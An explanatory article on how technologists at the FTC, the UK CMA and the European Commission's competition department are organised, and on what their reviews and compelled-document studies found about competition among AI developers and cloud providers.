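# Chief technologists at competition regulators and their analysis of AI markets

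## The technologists' posts, teams and powers

A competition regulator is a public authority that enforces the law against monopolies, cartels and harmful mergers. Lawyers and economists have traditionally done most of this work. Since the 2010s, regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have also hired technologists, who are specialists in software, data, security or product design. Some agencies have appointed a chief technologist, or chief technology officer, to lead their technologists. The main examples are the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the European Commission's competition department, known as DG COMP.

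The AI business that these agencies examine has several layers, together called the AI stack: chips at the bottom, then cloud computing, then data and models, then applications. An AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains foundation models, large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Training and running them takes compute, the specialised chips and the data centres around them. Developers often get compute from a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing over the internet; the largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In a partnership, a cloud provider invests in a developer without buying it outright, and also supplies it with compute. One worry about such deals is switching costs, the money, time or engineering work that a customer loses by changing supplier. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, may ease that worry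 because a customer can take the model to another supplier.

Regulators gather evidence about AI markets in three main ways. A market review studies how a market works without accusing any company of breaking the law. Officials can do much of it with public material and interviews, as the CMA did for its 2023 review of foundation models. In a 6(b) study, named after a section of the FTC Act, the FTC can compel companies to answer questions and produce documents, as it did for its study of AI partnerships. Merger control lets regulators examine deals that bring companies under common control or influence, and block or change them if necessary. Technologists can contribute to all of this work, but the agency's leaders make the final decisions. A blog post by technology staff therefore carries less legal weight than a report the agency publishes with their help, and far less than a decision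 to sue.

### Why agencies of lawyers and economists hired engineers

Regulators have long borrowed technical knowledge. In the 1930s, when radio advertisers were promising relief from rheumatism and bunions, the FTC created a Special Board of Investigation to study broadcast transcripts in bulk. Its staff asked for product samples and formulas, and consulted scientists and doctors at other federal agencies. Stephanie Nguyen, the FTC's chief technologist until early 2025, described the board's work in the agency's *A Century of Technological Evolution at the Federal Trade Commission*. She wrote that technology now changed too fast, and affected too many of the FTC's cases, for the agency to rely only on experts engaged case by case.

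Economists can estimate how a company's conduct affects prices or market entry, but it takes an engineer to judge whether a phone maker could open up a feature without weakening its security. The competition-law researcher Todd Davies (2025), in *Who are Tech Experts and What Can They Bring to Competition Enforcement?*, gives an example from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that sets rules for the largest digital platforms. Google gave outside versions of Android access to a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer, instead of the phone's hardware. The DMA lets a platform take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of its system, and someone at the regulator has to understand the engineering trade-offs to judge whether this step was reasonable.

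On a typical case, a technologist's work starts before any documents arrive. A company that runs a ranking algorithm will usually keep experiment logs and a history of changes to its code, and an engineer knows to ask for them by name. When the evidence comes in, the technologist helps the lawyers understand it, then examines the company's technical justifications for its conduct. FTC staff, for instance, have argued that privacy and security need not conflict with interoperability (the ability of rival products to work together), and have said they will check whether a company that claims such a conflict is using it as a pretext.

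Technologists also help to design remedies. Nguyen's examples include orders that require a company to adopt phishing-resistant login checks, or to publish and follow a schedule for deleting customers' data. In other cases the FTC has ordered companies to delete models or algorithms trained on improperly obtained data. These are all consumer protection orders; the FTC enforces both consumer protection and competition law. Engineers can make such orders specific enough to check, but a remedy for a concentrated market is harder to design.

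Davies's main point is that the word "technologist" covers people with quite different skills. Software engineers can judge whether a technical justification is sound and suggest workable remedies. Site reliability engineers, who keep services running, understand what happens when much of the economy depends on a few platforms. Data scientists find patterns in large bodies of evidence, and their skills overlap most with those of economists. A user experience designer can tell whether a company's choice screen follows the spirit of a rule or only its letter. Davies also lists project managers, who are good at noticing when a company exaggerates how burdensome a rule would be, and computer scientists, who can assess an algorithm's privacy guarantees or explain how AI training works. An agency that hires ten data scientists therefore still lacks some of these skills. Davies was a software engineer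 at Google for six years before his doctorate, and his list is an informed opinion that isn't based on measured results, but it fits the job descriptions that agencies have published fairly well.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC created the post of chief technologist during Barack Obama's presidency, when it wanted advice on new policy questions that technology raised, Jody Godoy reported for Reuters. The FTC's *Organization Chart* of January 2020 lists the post within the chairman's office as vacant. Erie Meyer became top technologist in June 2021 and left within months for another agency. Justin Brookman, who had been a policy director in an earlier FTC technology office, said in Digiday's *As the FTC takes aim at tech giants* that the commission had struggled for years to bring in technologists.

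Nguyen followed, becoming acting chief technologist in October 2021 and chief technologist on 3 October 2022. She specialised in human-computer interaction. According to her FTC biography, she had built public services at the White House's US Digital Service and investigated hidden fees and discriminatory insurance pricing as a researcher. In February 2023 the commissioners voted 4-0 to create an Office of Technology, which she led. The FTC asked the office to support investigations and lawsuits, advise staff and commissioners on policy and research, including 6(b) studies, and follow market trends through contact with outside experts and the public.

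The new office was to double the number of technologists at the agency, according to FedScoop's *Federal Trade Commission launches an Office of Technology*. Technologists already worked in some of the FTC's divisions, but the office added a central team that could move between the consumer protection and competition bureaus. Nguyen called the office a "key nexus point" for the two in Marketplace's *How the FTC's new technology office will regulate Big Tech*. By January 2025 its staff included software and privacy engineers, user experience researchers, data scientists and investigative journalists.

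Nguyen's office also tried to spread the model. In 2024 FTC staff published a report on building technical capacity in law enforcement agencies, which described what they had learned from creating the office. *Technology is at an Inflection Point*, the FTC's summary of its work under the chair Lina Khan, records a technology forum with 21 competition agencies from other countries, where officials compared methods and discussed how to build their own teams. In a joint statement of principles with 24 member countries of the International Competition Network, an association of competition authorities, the FTC committed to keep strengthening its own capacity. The summary is the outgoing leadership's account of its own record, so it is better evidence of what the FTC did than of how well its efforts worked.

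The office's leadership changed with the presidency. In February 2025 the new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, brought in Jake Denton, a technology policy researcher from the conservative Heritage Foundation, whose predecessor was a designer of digital services. Denton had accused large technology companies of exploiting weak antitrust enforcement "to kill competition" in an essay quoted in Axios' *Scoop*, so his appointment did not signal a softer line towards them. At the end of February the FTC dismissed around a dozen employees, some of them in the Office of Technology, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FTC removes around a dozen staff* (2025).

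By the end of the year, Denton was no longer listed as head of the office. The FTC's *Organization Chart* (2025), dated 5 December, lists Ian Mason as acting head, and the FTC's page for the office also gives his title as acting chief technology officer. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, which Ferguson sent to Congress in April 2026, still lists the Office of Technology among the agency's support offices and gives no separate headcount for it. The request covers 1,183 full-time positions across the FTC, including 294 for all types of support.

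The FTC as a whole shrank from the equivalent of 1,292 full-time staff in fiscal year 2024 to 1,225 in 2025. Ferguson told a House committee in May 2025 that he wanted to cut staff to around 1,100, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Says He Wants to Reduce Agency Staffing Levels by 15%* (2025). Congress then cut the agency's funding from $425.7 million to $383.6 million for 2026. These figures don't count the technologists separately, but a central support team is vulnerable to cuts when a law enforcement agency has to protect its casework.

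The FTC's chief technology officer is separate from its chief information officer, who runs the agency's own systems. Mark Gray held the latter job from 2020 until July 2026, and was also chief data officer and chief AI officer. That last title concerned the FTC's own use of AI. GovCIO's *FTC CIO Mark Gray Departs After 6 Years* credits him with an inventory of the agency's AI tools and a board to oversee them. The two jobs overlap in one area, the tools for investigations. Shortly before Gray left, the FTC won $14.6 million from a federal modernisation fund for a platform to process large investigative datasets with AI-enabled tools. The information office builds such a platform, and case teams use it in their investigations.

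The FTC's legal powers give its technologists access to material that outside researchers rarely see. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must report certain deals before completing them, so staff can investigate while the buyer and the target are still separate. The commission can also use a 6(b) study to examine an industry without first alleging an offence. It can sue as well, and in April 2026 it was litigating a monopoly case against Amazon.

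### The Competition and Markets Authority

The CMA built its team earlier and made it larger. It announced a Data, Technology and Analytics (DaTA) unit in October 2018 and reported the following May that it had recruited 15 data scientists in six months (CMA, 2019). Stefan Hunt led the work in those years as chief data and technology insight officer. The unit then added other disciplines, which Hunt lists in *The technology-led transformation of competition and consumer agencies* as engineering, technology insight, behavioural science, digital forensics and eDiscovery (the electronic search of documents for legal evidence).

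Karen Croxson, an economist who had run research at the UK's financial regulator, joined the CMA in September 2023 and became its chief data, technology and insight officer on 2 April 2024. Her remit is wider than that of the FTC's chief technologist. According to the CMA's *Chief Data, Technology and Insight Officer* page, she oversees the DaTA unit, the analysis of new technologies and the CMA's internal systems. At the FTC, the chief information officer is responsible for internal systems. The CMA (2026) still listed her in the role in May 2026, with two senior directors under her, one for technology and digital and the other for insights, analytics and AI.

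Davies wrote in December 2025 that the DaTA unit had over 80 staff, a figure that includes behavioural scientists and forensic specialists as well as engineers. The most detailed breakdown dates from October 2023, when Will Hayter (2023), then senior director of the CMA's Digital Markets Unit, wrote to a House of Lords committee examining large language models. The DaTA team then had nine data scientists, three data engineers and 20 technologists, with funding approved for eight more data scientists and engineers. So the CMA had fewer data scientists in 2023 than it had recruited by 2019, although the unit had broadened. Hayter told the committee that the CMA was competing with private companies for people with AI and engineering skills.

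The committee had asked how many staff specialised in AI governance, and the answer was none. Hayter explained that the CMA forms a mixed team of policy, legal, economic and technology staff for each project and reassigns them when it ends. About 15 to 20 people had worked on the foundation models review, the equivalent of about ten full-time staff over four months. Six staff in the DaTA and Digital Markets units had also worked on AI policy initiatives, and between two and four people monitored emerging technologies. This arrangement lets an engineer who has studied app stores use that knowledge in a study of AI, but it can also scatter expertise between projects. Hayter said the CMA was trying to build more lasting AI knowledge in the two units. Jon Menon (2026), in *Digital markets unit at UK's CMA has shrunk*, reported that staffing in the Digital Markets Unit had fallen by 16 percent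 since it gained new powers over the largest technology companies.

The CMA can review mergers, enforce competition and consumer law, and study or investigate whole markets. But in 2023, however skilled its staff, it could not make a company run a test. If officials suspected that a chatbot favoured its owner's products, they could not require the company to enter a set of prompts and hand over the answers. A bill then before Parliament, now law, lets the CMA observe and test the systems of companies it designates as having strategic market status, a label for the most powerful digital firms. Hayter pointed out that the testing power would not extend to ordinary competition and consumer cases. Even for designated firms, he expected the CMA mostly to review a company's own plans for checking its language models. The CMA had not audited any language models by then, although it had completed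 around ten comparable investigations of other large systems in five years.

### The European Commission's competition department

On 16 October 2025 the Commission announced the appointment of Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye as DG COMP's first chief technology officer. He was a professor of applied mathematics and computer science at Imperial College London, where he led a laboratory on AI security and privacy, according to MLex's *Former commission adviser to head up EU antitrust watchdog's technology office* (2025).

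He had already spent a year as a special adviser to Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, writing *Competition policy for the digital era* with the economist Jacques Crémer and the lawyer Heike Schweitzer. The 133-page report came out on 4 April 2019, according to Bird & Bird's *EC Expert Group calls for changes to antitrust enforcement in digital markets*. One of its themes was why a better product may fail to displace a digital incumbent. If people use a service because others use it, a rival has to persuade many of them to switch together. Tom Rutland summed up the report's advice in his headline, *Don't break up digital giants, force them to give users data access*. The report predates the current AI business, so it shows how de Montjoye approaches market power but says little about his view of AI partnerships.

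The department he joined handles mergers, cartels, abuse of market power and state aid (government support to companies). It has its own data analysis and technology unit, and the Commission has added several technologists to the team that enforces the DMA. The new officer therefore works alongside specialists hired for particular laws and cases.

### How the three designs compare

The FTC's central office is the most exposed to politics. Its chief serves under a chairman whom the president designates, and between January and December 2025 the leadership passed from Nguyen to Denton to Mason. A chief technologist with the chairman's confidence can quickly get engineers into many cases, as Nguyen did, but a successor can let the practice lapse just as quickly. The CMA has more depth and steadier leadership, with two chiefs since 2018, though Croxson is also responsible for the agency's own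 IT. A professor brings DG COMP scientific standing and some independence from the industry, but no one person has all the skills Davies describes, so much depends on the staff around the professor. Comparing the three agencies' results is a poor way to judge which design is best, because the agencies also work under different laws.

All of them must also connect technical findings to legal questions, which hiring alone will not achieve. An engineer may correctly report that a company could have built its product in another way, but the lawyer needs to know whether the law required it to and what evidence would persuade a judge. Davies warns that without careful integration technical knowledge can become "lost in translation", and may then do more harm than good. He supports the formal role of "competition technologist" suggested in a CMA discussion paper, and wants agencies to train their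 technical recruits in law, which would take time and money at the start. De Montjoye gained something close to this training by writing with a lawyer and an economist for a year, but few engineers arrive at a regulator with that preparation.

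## Market reviews built on public evidence and interviews

The CMA launched a market review of AI foundation models on 4 May 2023, after its staff had made them a priority in a 2022 scan of future technologies (CMA, 2023). It published an initial report on 18 September 2023, an update paper on 11 April 2024, and a longer technical update five days later.

The CMA launched its review of AI foundation models when ChatGPT was five months old. In the launch document, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, and its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, justified the early start by pointing to the internet and the smartphone, which had both brought a burst of new companies. Cardell and Bokkerink warned that such periods can end with power in fewer hands if nothing keeps the market open.

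### The evidence behind the CMA's review

The team planned to read existing research, send short information requests to developers, suppliers, customers and investors, and hold meetings. It left out copyright, privacy, jobs and any detailed study of how chips are made and supplied. Chips soon proved hard to leave out, and in 2024 the CMA promised a separate paper on them.

For the initial report, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), the team heard from more than 70 stakeholders, including AI developers, businesses that used their models, consumer and industry groups, and academics. The CMA had said at the start that it would not publish summaries of their submissions, and the report attributes many claims only to "one stakeholder" or "some stakeholders". Readers therefore can't tell, for example, whether the claim that start-ups struggle to get compute came from a start-up, a cloud provider or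 an academic.

It is equally hard to tell how much the technologists contributed. Hayter's letter to the Lords committee gives the size and mix of the team, but the CMA's description of its method doesn't mention the data and technology unit. The technical chapters explain how a model learns which words give context to others, and how engineers can shrink a trained model to run on a phone. Someone with an engineer's training probably wrote or checked these chapters, but the CMA published the whole report as its own work.

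The team used a Stanford University database to list 160 models from dozens of organisations, and classed 68 of them as open because anyone could obtain their weights. The list makes the field look more crowded than it was, because Google alone accounted for 38 entries, many models earned no revenue, and some were already obsolete. The CMA found no systematic figures on users, usage or revenue, so it could not say which models led the market. That is a large gap for a competition regulator, because market power depends on what customers buy and what alternatives they have.

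### What decides how many developers survive

The CMA examined whether a new developer could get each resource it needs. Most of the difficulty lies in pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model acquires its general abilities from huge amounts of text or images. Fine-tuning, which adapts the pre-trained model to a particular job, requires much less of each resource.

In 2023 the data for pre-training was mostly free. Meta's LLaMA and OpenAI's GPT-3 were trained entirely on freely available sources. But researchers had warned that developers could use up the good public text within three years, and websites such as Reddit and Stack Overflow had begun to charge more for their data. If private data became necessary, companies that already owned a search engine or a video site would benefit. Website owners rarely block a search engine's crawler, because they want to appear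 in its results. One stakeholder estimated that cleaning an ordinary web crawl to a comparable standard would cost tens of millions of dollars.

Compute was the harder problem. The compute for the largest LLaMA model cost about $4 million by one estimate, while OpenAI reportedly spent more than $100 million developing GPT-4. A developer without its own data centres could rent chips on demand, at a high price and with no guarantee of getting them. It could reserve them for one to three years, often after a wait of six to nine months. Or it could partner with a cloud provider for lower prices and higher priority. Only a few developers had secured such a partnership, which some stakeholders called "critically important". The developers that most needed compute therefore had good reason to tie themselves to cloud providers that might also sell competing models.

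Skilled people tend to go where the chips are, because engineers learn to pre-train a large model by doing it and few places outside the largest companies have the equipment. The CMA was less worried about funding, at least in 2023. The French developer Mistral had raised $113 million four weeks after it was founded, and Inflection AI and Anthropic had each raised $1.5 billion.

How many developers can compete despite these hurdles depends on how the technology develops. Performance had risen fairly predictably as developers added parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), data and compute. If that continued, and most customers wanted the best model available, each generation would cost more and only a handful of companies could pay for it. But a small model may be enough for a business that wants to sort customer reviews or write product descriptions, so a developer can compete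 for that business without matching the leaders. The CMA also considered the possibility that a few general models would become good enough at everything. Customers would then need fewer suppliers, and the market could shrink to a few companies even if none of them broke any rules.

Open-weight models lower a newcomer's costs because it can skip pre-training. Researchers had fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA into capable chatbots for between $100 and $600. Vicuna's developers claimed that their chatbot, one of these, had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, though the CMA pointed out that no accepted test could confirm such a figure. The saving also lasts only as long as someone else pays for the base model and keeps releasing new ones. A prominent developer of open models told the CMA that it intended to stop releasing them. Licences can also restrict who uses a model and for what. Meta at first allowed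 LLaMA only for research, and its commercial licence for Llama 2 excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

A company that is strong in chips, cloud computing or consumer products could extend its power to models. A cloud provider could give rivals less compute, or worse terms, than it gives its own developers and partners. The owner of a search engine or office software could build in its own model and rely on most people to keep the default. Either tactic would hurt competition only if the company had power in the market where it is already strong and a reason to use it. In 2023 the CMA was unsure that these conditions held. Businesses told it that they could switch between models fairly easily, and many could try one before committing. But it foresaw a new barrier to switching, because people whose assistant had learned their writing style would have to start again with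 a rival's.

### The risks and principles of 2024

Over the following winter the CMA met more than 30 stakeholders about the report, held a workshop with 45 people from universities and civil society, and spoke to about 20 stakeholders again in 2024. It set out its conclusions in the update paper, *AI Foundation Models* (2024). Developers had released more than 120 models since September, bringing the known total to over 330. Google and Anthropic claimed to have matched or beaten GPT-4 on some tests, and several companies had announced chips to compete with Nvidia, the leading supplier.

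Much of that was good news for competition, yet the CMA reported a "marked increase in concern" about the growing presence of a few large companies at every layer of the AI stack. These companies controlled inputs that developers needed and products through which people would use AI. They also risked losing business, since a good chatbot might draw people away from a search engine. The CMA concluded that they could have the ability and the incentive to shape the new markets in their own interest.

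The CMA named three linked risks. Companies that control compute, data or expertise might restrict access to shield themselves from competition. Companies that are powerful in consumer or business products might use that power to distort the choice of AI services. Partnerships between key players might strengthen or extend their existing power. The CMA counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Nvidia. It accepted that such deals can help competition and may be essential to independent developers, but suspected that some companies had structured theirs to avoid merger control.

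The count of 90 shows how widely the six companies had spread their ties, but not how much influence any of them gained, because it includes investments, supply contracts and distribution deals alike. Inflection AI is a more telling example. The CMA's 2023 report had cited the company's $1.5 billion in funding among the signs that start-ups could raise money. Despite this funding, Inflection's chief executive and other staff had left to join Microsoft by the time of the update.

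The review also produced a set of principles for the industry. The CMA proposed seven in September 2023 and settled on six in April 2024. Silicon UK's *UK Regulator Flags Competition Risks Of AI Foundation Models* lists the six in short form.

| Proposed in 2023 | Final version in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Access | Developers have continuing access to key inputs, and partnerships and integrated companies do not reduce others' ability to compete |
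| Diversity | The market sustains a range of models and model types |
| Choice | Businesses and consumers can decide how to use models and switch between them |
| Flexibility | Merged into choice |
| Fair dealing | Companies do not use anti-competitive bundling or tying, or favour their own products unfairly |
| Transparency | Businesses and consumers have the right information about a model's risks and limits |
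| Accountability | Developers and deployers take responsibility for the parts of the chain they control |

The CMA's technical update, *AI Foundation Models* (2024), combined the principles of choice and flexibility, which it said had the same aim, and tied accountability more closely to transparency. A company that builds a service on someone else's model can warn its customers about errors only if the developer has told it what to expect. Almost all the stakeholders thought the principles covered the right issues, but agreeing was easy because the principles carry no penalty. To do more than urge companies to follow them, the CMA would need to use its legal powers.

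### The FTC technologists' public work

The FTC's technologists also published work over the same months, but their pieces were shorter and read more like arguments. In March 2023 the agency asked for public comments on the business practices of cloud providers. In a summary that November, FTC staff reported complaints about restrictive software licences, fees for moving data out of a cloud, and contracts that commit customers to a minimum spend. Because anyone could respond, the inquiry was a good way to collect complaints, but it couldn't reliably establish how common the problems were.

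On 29 June 2023, staff of the FTC's Bureau of Competition and Office of Technology published a joint post, *Generative AI Raises Competition Concerns*, naming data, talent and compute as the essential building blocks of generative AI. They warned, as the CMA did three months later, that a company strong in cloud computing might favour its own models or those of its partners, and that an established company might bundle AI with products people already used. They added that large companies might buy young rivals instead of competing with them. The post names fifteen contributors, including Nguyen, so the technologists' part is better documented than in the CMA's much longer report. But the post had less authority, since it reported no interviews or new data and was not binding.

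The staff used image generators to show the effects of open release. Once open versions appeared, other developers improved them so quickly that they overtook the proprietary models that had inspired them. Openness also let malicious users remove the safeguards and make intimate images of people without their consent. The staff also described an "open first, closed later" tactic, in which a company gives software away until it has enough customers and data, then closes access. The CMA cited this passage in its own report, so the two agencies' agreement on this point does not amount to two independent findings.

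In January 2024 the Office of Technology held a Tech Summit on AI, with panels covering the AI stack from chips and cloud computing to consumer applications. Lina Khan used the event to announce the 6(b) study of partnerships, which, unlike a public discussion, could compel answers. In July 2024 the office's staff returned to open release in *On Open-Weights Foundation Models*. They preferred "open-weights" to "open source" because a developer can publish a model's weights while withholding its training data or restricting its use. They argued that such models could drive innovation, lower costs and increase consumer choice.

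The FTC staff stressed that companies might lock in scarce engineers with non-compete clauses, which stop people from joining a rival, but the CMA reported that no stakeholder had complained about them. The FTC had proposed a rule against such clauses that January, so its staff may already have had the problem in mind.

The more important difference concerns learning from users. The FTC staff wrote that AI products can improve as more people use them, which would give an early leader a growing advantage. The CMA was less sure. People's use of a model did not immediately improve it, because developers had to review the feedback before using it to train a later version, which limited how much they could use. But one company with many users said it had seen no diminishing returns from their feedback. The CMA's position fits the engineering of the time better, though it doesn't rule out a slower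 advantage that builds up from one version to the next. Stakeholders still disagreed about the size of that advantage by the 2024 update.

The FTC and CMA also differed in tone. The FTC wrote as a law enforcer and listed conduct it might pursue. In November 2023 it made it easier for staff to issue compulsory demands in AI investigations, according to TechREG Chronicle's *Antitrust Agencies Identify Generative AI Concerns*. The CMA began by describing both good and bad outcomes and issued its stronger warnings only in 2024.

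### Too early, or too cautious?

One objection to such an early review is that it presumes harm, because the CMA described possible problems before anyone could know whether they would occur. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright made a narrower criticism, that the CMA had counted one concern twice: feedback from users in other markets might help a developer, but that is a data advantage and has little to do with who entered first.

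Others wanted the CMA to go further. In *The shaky foundations of the UK's AI response*, Cowen, Yakhno and Russell called the report "too indecisive" and said its optimism about the risk of monopoly conflicted with recent events.

The charges of haste and indecision both arise because the CMA attached no probabilities to its scenarios. It had acknowledged that the scenarios were simplified and that it did not claim any of them would happen. In its update paper, the CMA answered the charge of acting too soon by saying it would watch for companies using partnerships to suppress a competitive threat, even one that might never have developed. This is a sensible reason to monitor a market, since a rival stifled early leaves little evidence of what it might have become, but it is a weak basis for blocking a particular deal. The CMA said it would judge each partnership on its own facts.

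Critics and contributors may both have something to gain. A cloud provider benefits if regulators believe that compute is easy to get, while a start-up looking for cheaper compute benefits if they believe it is hard to get. Meta released the open-weight models on which much of the independent work depended, so a principle that favours a diversity of models suits its strategy, but it is also one of the six companies in the CMA's partnership count. Its Open Loop programme studied the principles with the consultancy Accenture in *Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles* (2025). Open Loop's stated purpose is to help develop effective, evidence-based policy by collecting detailed feedback on rules and voluntary frameworks. Such feedback can reveal where a principle is unclear in practice. But a regulated company sponsored the study, and its partner sells AI services, so the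 CMA would need to hear from their rivals and customers as well.

### How the early expectations fared

The CMA's technical update was a first test of its 2023 expectations. Open release was holding up. The CMA counted 52 open models and 21 closed or limited ones among those that appeared between September 2023 and March 2024. But the count doesn't measure quality, and in the 2023 comparison GPT-4 had scored 86.4 on a broad test of knowledge, against 68.9 for the largest Llama 2 model. Even with many open models, there is still a danger that a developer will stop releasing its weights once it has built up a following.

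Small models had improved too. Microsoft claimed that its Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on some tests of coding and common-sense reasoning. Stability AI had released models that could run on a laptop. This supports the CMA's more hopeful scenario, in which smaller developers can offer something good enough for the many jobs that don't need the newest model. However, Phi-2 came from one of the six companies the CMA was worried about. Concern about private data had eased as well. By April 2024 the CMA understood that developers regarded no single source of data as essential, but it warned that some sources could still become so.

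Less had changed at the frontier, where the most capable models still needed a great deal of compute and advanced chips were scarce. The CMA heard that the cost of these chips might be holding back some developers' research. Even if small models keep improving for years, most independent frontier developers could still be renting compute from the same three cloud providers. Most of the terms of these rentals are in private contracts that public reviews could not examine.

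## What compelled documents showed about lab and cloud partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to hand over the private contracts behind three partnerships, along with internal papers about them. The staff of the FTC's Office of Technology reported what they found in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), released on 17 January, shortly before Nguyen left. They wrote it under their own name, and the commissioners voted only to let them release it.

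The CMA had counted partnerships from the outside, but the FTC looked inside Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic, which press reports suggested were the largest.

### What the companies had to hand over

The orders covered five areas. The FTC asked for the agreements and the reasons for them, and for evidence of how far each partner influenced the other's products, prices and staffing. It asked for senior managers' analyses of how the deals would affect competition, and for their papers since January 2022 on exclusivity and the supply of compute. It also asked for whatever the companies had told other governments, some of which were examining the same deals.

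The companies supplied information until September 2024, and staff added public material up to January 2025. To protect trade secrets, staff blacked out many passages and usually wrote "at least one partnership" or "multiple partnerships" without saying which. "At least one" could mean one, two or three partnerships, and "multiple" could mean two or three. Readers therefore can't reconstruct a whole deal. For instance, the partnership with the strictest rule on releasing models may not be the one in which the cloud provider saw its partner's weekly revenue.

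### How the money went round

The sums in the FTC staff report come from press reports and company announcements.

| | Microsoft–OpenAI | Amazon–Anthropic | Google–Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported investment | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Developer's reported commitment to spend on the partner's cloud | "Billions" | At least $4 billion | At least $3 billion |

Dividing one row by the other would be misleading because the sums cover different periods. Amazon's $8 billion includes $4 billion announced in November 2024, but Anthropic's $4 billion commitment dates from 2023 and excludes anything it promised in return for the second investment. Some of the investments were also commitments that the provider had not yet paid in full. By June 2026, Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion of a $13 billion commitment, according to the Chinese business journalist 陆 (2026) in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*.

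FTC staff called the pattern circular spending: a provider invests in a developer, which spends much of the money on the provider's cloud. Suppose a provider invests $4 billion and the developer spends all of it on the provider's compute. If supplying that compute costs the provider 60% of the price (a hypothetical figure), it pays out $4 billion, takes in $4 billion of revenue and spends $2.4 billion on providing the service. Its net outlay is $2.4 billion, for a stake with a headline price of $4 billion. In general:

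net outlay = investment − cloud spending × (1 − cost as a share of price)

A steep discount raises the cost share and shrinks the saving. At a hypothetical cost share of 90%, the provider would be $3.6 billion out of pocket. In a compute shortage the saving could disappear, because the provider could have sold the same compute to someone else at full price. Timing also matters, since a provider may invest at the start and earn the revenue over several years. Anthropic's 2023 commitment to Amazon lasted five years.

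One provider had said publicly that it kept its investment decisions separate from its cloud sales, but internal documents suggested to staff that more than one company saw the two as linked. One provider's list of strategic reasons for a partnership began with the large cloud commitment. In another document, a provider reasoned that it risked little because it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. Suppliers in many industries finance their customers for similar reasons. Such financing becomes a competition problem if it also shields the supplier from rivals, which depends on the other terms of the deal.

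### What else the partners exchanged

| Term | What it provided | Where staff found it |
|---|---|---|
| Equity and revenue shares | A stake in the developer or its profits, and a share of income from its models | Equity described for the partnerships generally; revenue shares in multiple |
| Consultation | Access for the provider's executives, or advance notice of important decisions | At least one |
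| Exclusivity or preference | Limits on the developer's dealings with other cloud providers | Multiple |
| Release parity | New models on the partner's cloud as soon as the developer sold them itself | At least one |
| Discounted compute | Lower prices for training and running models | Described for the partnerships generally |
| Model technology | Access to models, training methods or code | Multiple |
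| Embedded engineers | Staff from one partner working inside the other | At least one |
| Sales data | Customer numbers and revenue trends | At least one |
| Model outputs | Material for training the provider's own models | At least one |
| Joint chip design | The developer's advice on the provider's AI chips | Described for the partnerships generally |

Amazon and Google reportedly held shares in Anthropic without the votes that large shareholders normally get, so any influence they had would have come through contracts and regular contact. Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Some of the five companies recognised that a cloud provider might eventually buy its partner outright, though others were less receptive.

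The parity clause covered the developer's API, the interface through which customers' software uses a model. The developer could not release a model through its API before the model reached the partner's cloud, or keep a substantially better version for customers who bought directly. The partner's customers got new models quickly, but the developer lost a way to win them as direct customers.

Some of the discounts were much larger than certain advertised ones, such as the roughly 56% that Google publicly offered off some AI hardware over three years. But staff hadn't asked what discounts other big customers negotiated in private, so they couldn't tell whether the partners got special treatment or the usual bulk discount.

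The documents on model technology show that a partnership can either help create a competitor or remove one. At least one provider saw its partnership as a "bridge" to use until its own model became competitive. In other documents, a provider's executives agreed that it made no sense to pay for both a partner's AI work and their own. A regulator would need to know which attitude prevailed at which company, but the redactions hide that.

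One company called embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. A provider planned to train its models on its partner's outputs, which it thought could speed up its own development. At least one developer also sought training data from its provider's products.

Joint chip design has the clearest potential benefit to competition. A developer gets chips that suit its models, and the provider learns what a demanding customer needs. At least one provider also wanted to make sure a leading developer did not train only on a competitor's chips. This benefits the provider, but it could also give the rest of the market more choice of chips.

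### Three areas to watch

FTC staff then considered how these terms might harm competition, starting with access to compute. The FTC and the CMA had both warned in 2023 that a cloud provider might favour its partners over other developers, and a provider that owns part of a developer has a further reason to do so. If a large developer has promised its spending to one provider, rival providers also lose a customer that could have helped them expand.

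The documents confirmed that compute was scarce. One provider complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding chips. In 2023 a provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of capacity but couldn't sign long contracts. Neither document shows that a provider withheld compute from its partner's rivals, because in a shortage any supplier may prefer big customers with long contracts. Better evidence would be the provider's records of who got chips, and its offers to comparable developers before and after it invested. The case would be strong if the provider refused developers who would have matched the partner's price and contract length and who couldn't get compute elsewhere.

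Staff were similarly worried about engineers. They noted that the chief executives of Character.ai and Adept had taken senior jobs at Google and Amazon in 2024, much as Inflection's had joined Microsoft. Those moves came through separate deals, so they are weak evidence about the three partnerships. Hiring records from the partners and their rivals would be better evidence.

Switching costs were the next concern. A developer that cannot easily leave its cloud provider has little leverage when the provider raises prices or lets service slip, and a rival may fail to win the developer's business even with a better offer. Some barriers to leaving are contractual, such as spending commitments, exclusivity and fees for moving data out. Others are technical. Amazon's and Google's AI chips were available only through their own clouds, and Amazon's programming tools for its chips did not work with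 other chips. A developer that built its software around either company's chips would have to rewrite part of it to leave.

Staff used OpenAI's switch to Microsoft's cloud, announced in July 2019, to estimate how long it takes to change cloud providers. A change to OpenAI's public code in December 2020, labelled "move to azure", suggested the work was still going on 17 months later. This is thin evidence, since a late edit to one public project may have little to do with when the main systems moved. An investigator would want the developer's own migration plans and budgets, and examples of cheaper or better offers it turned down because moving would cost too much. Anthropic's partnerships with both Amazon and Google show that a developer could use two clouds, but not how easily it could shift work between them.

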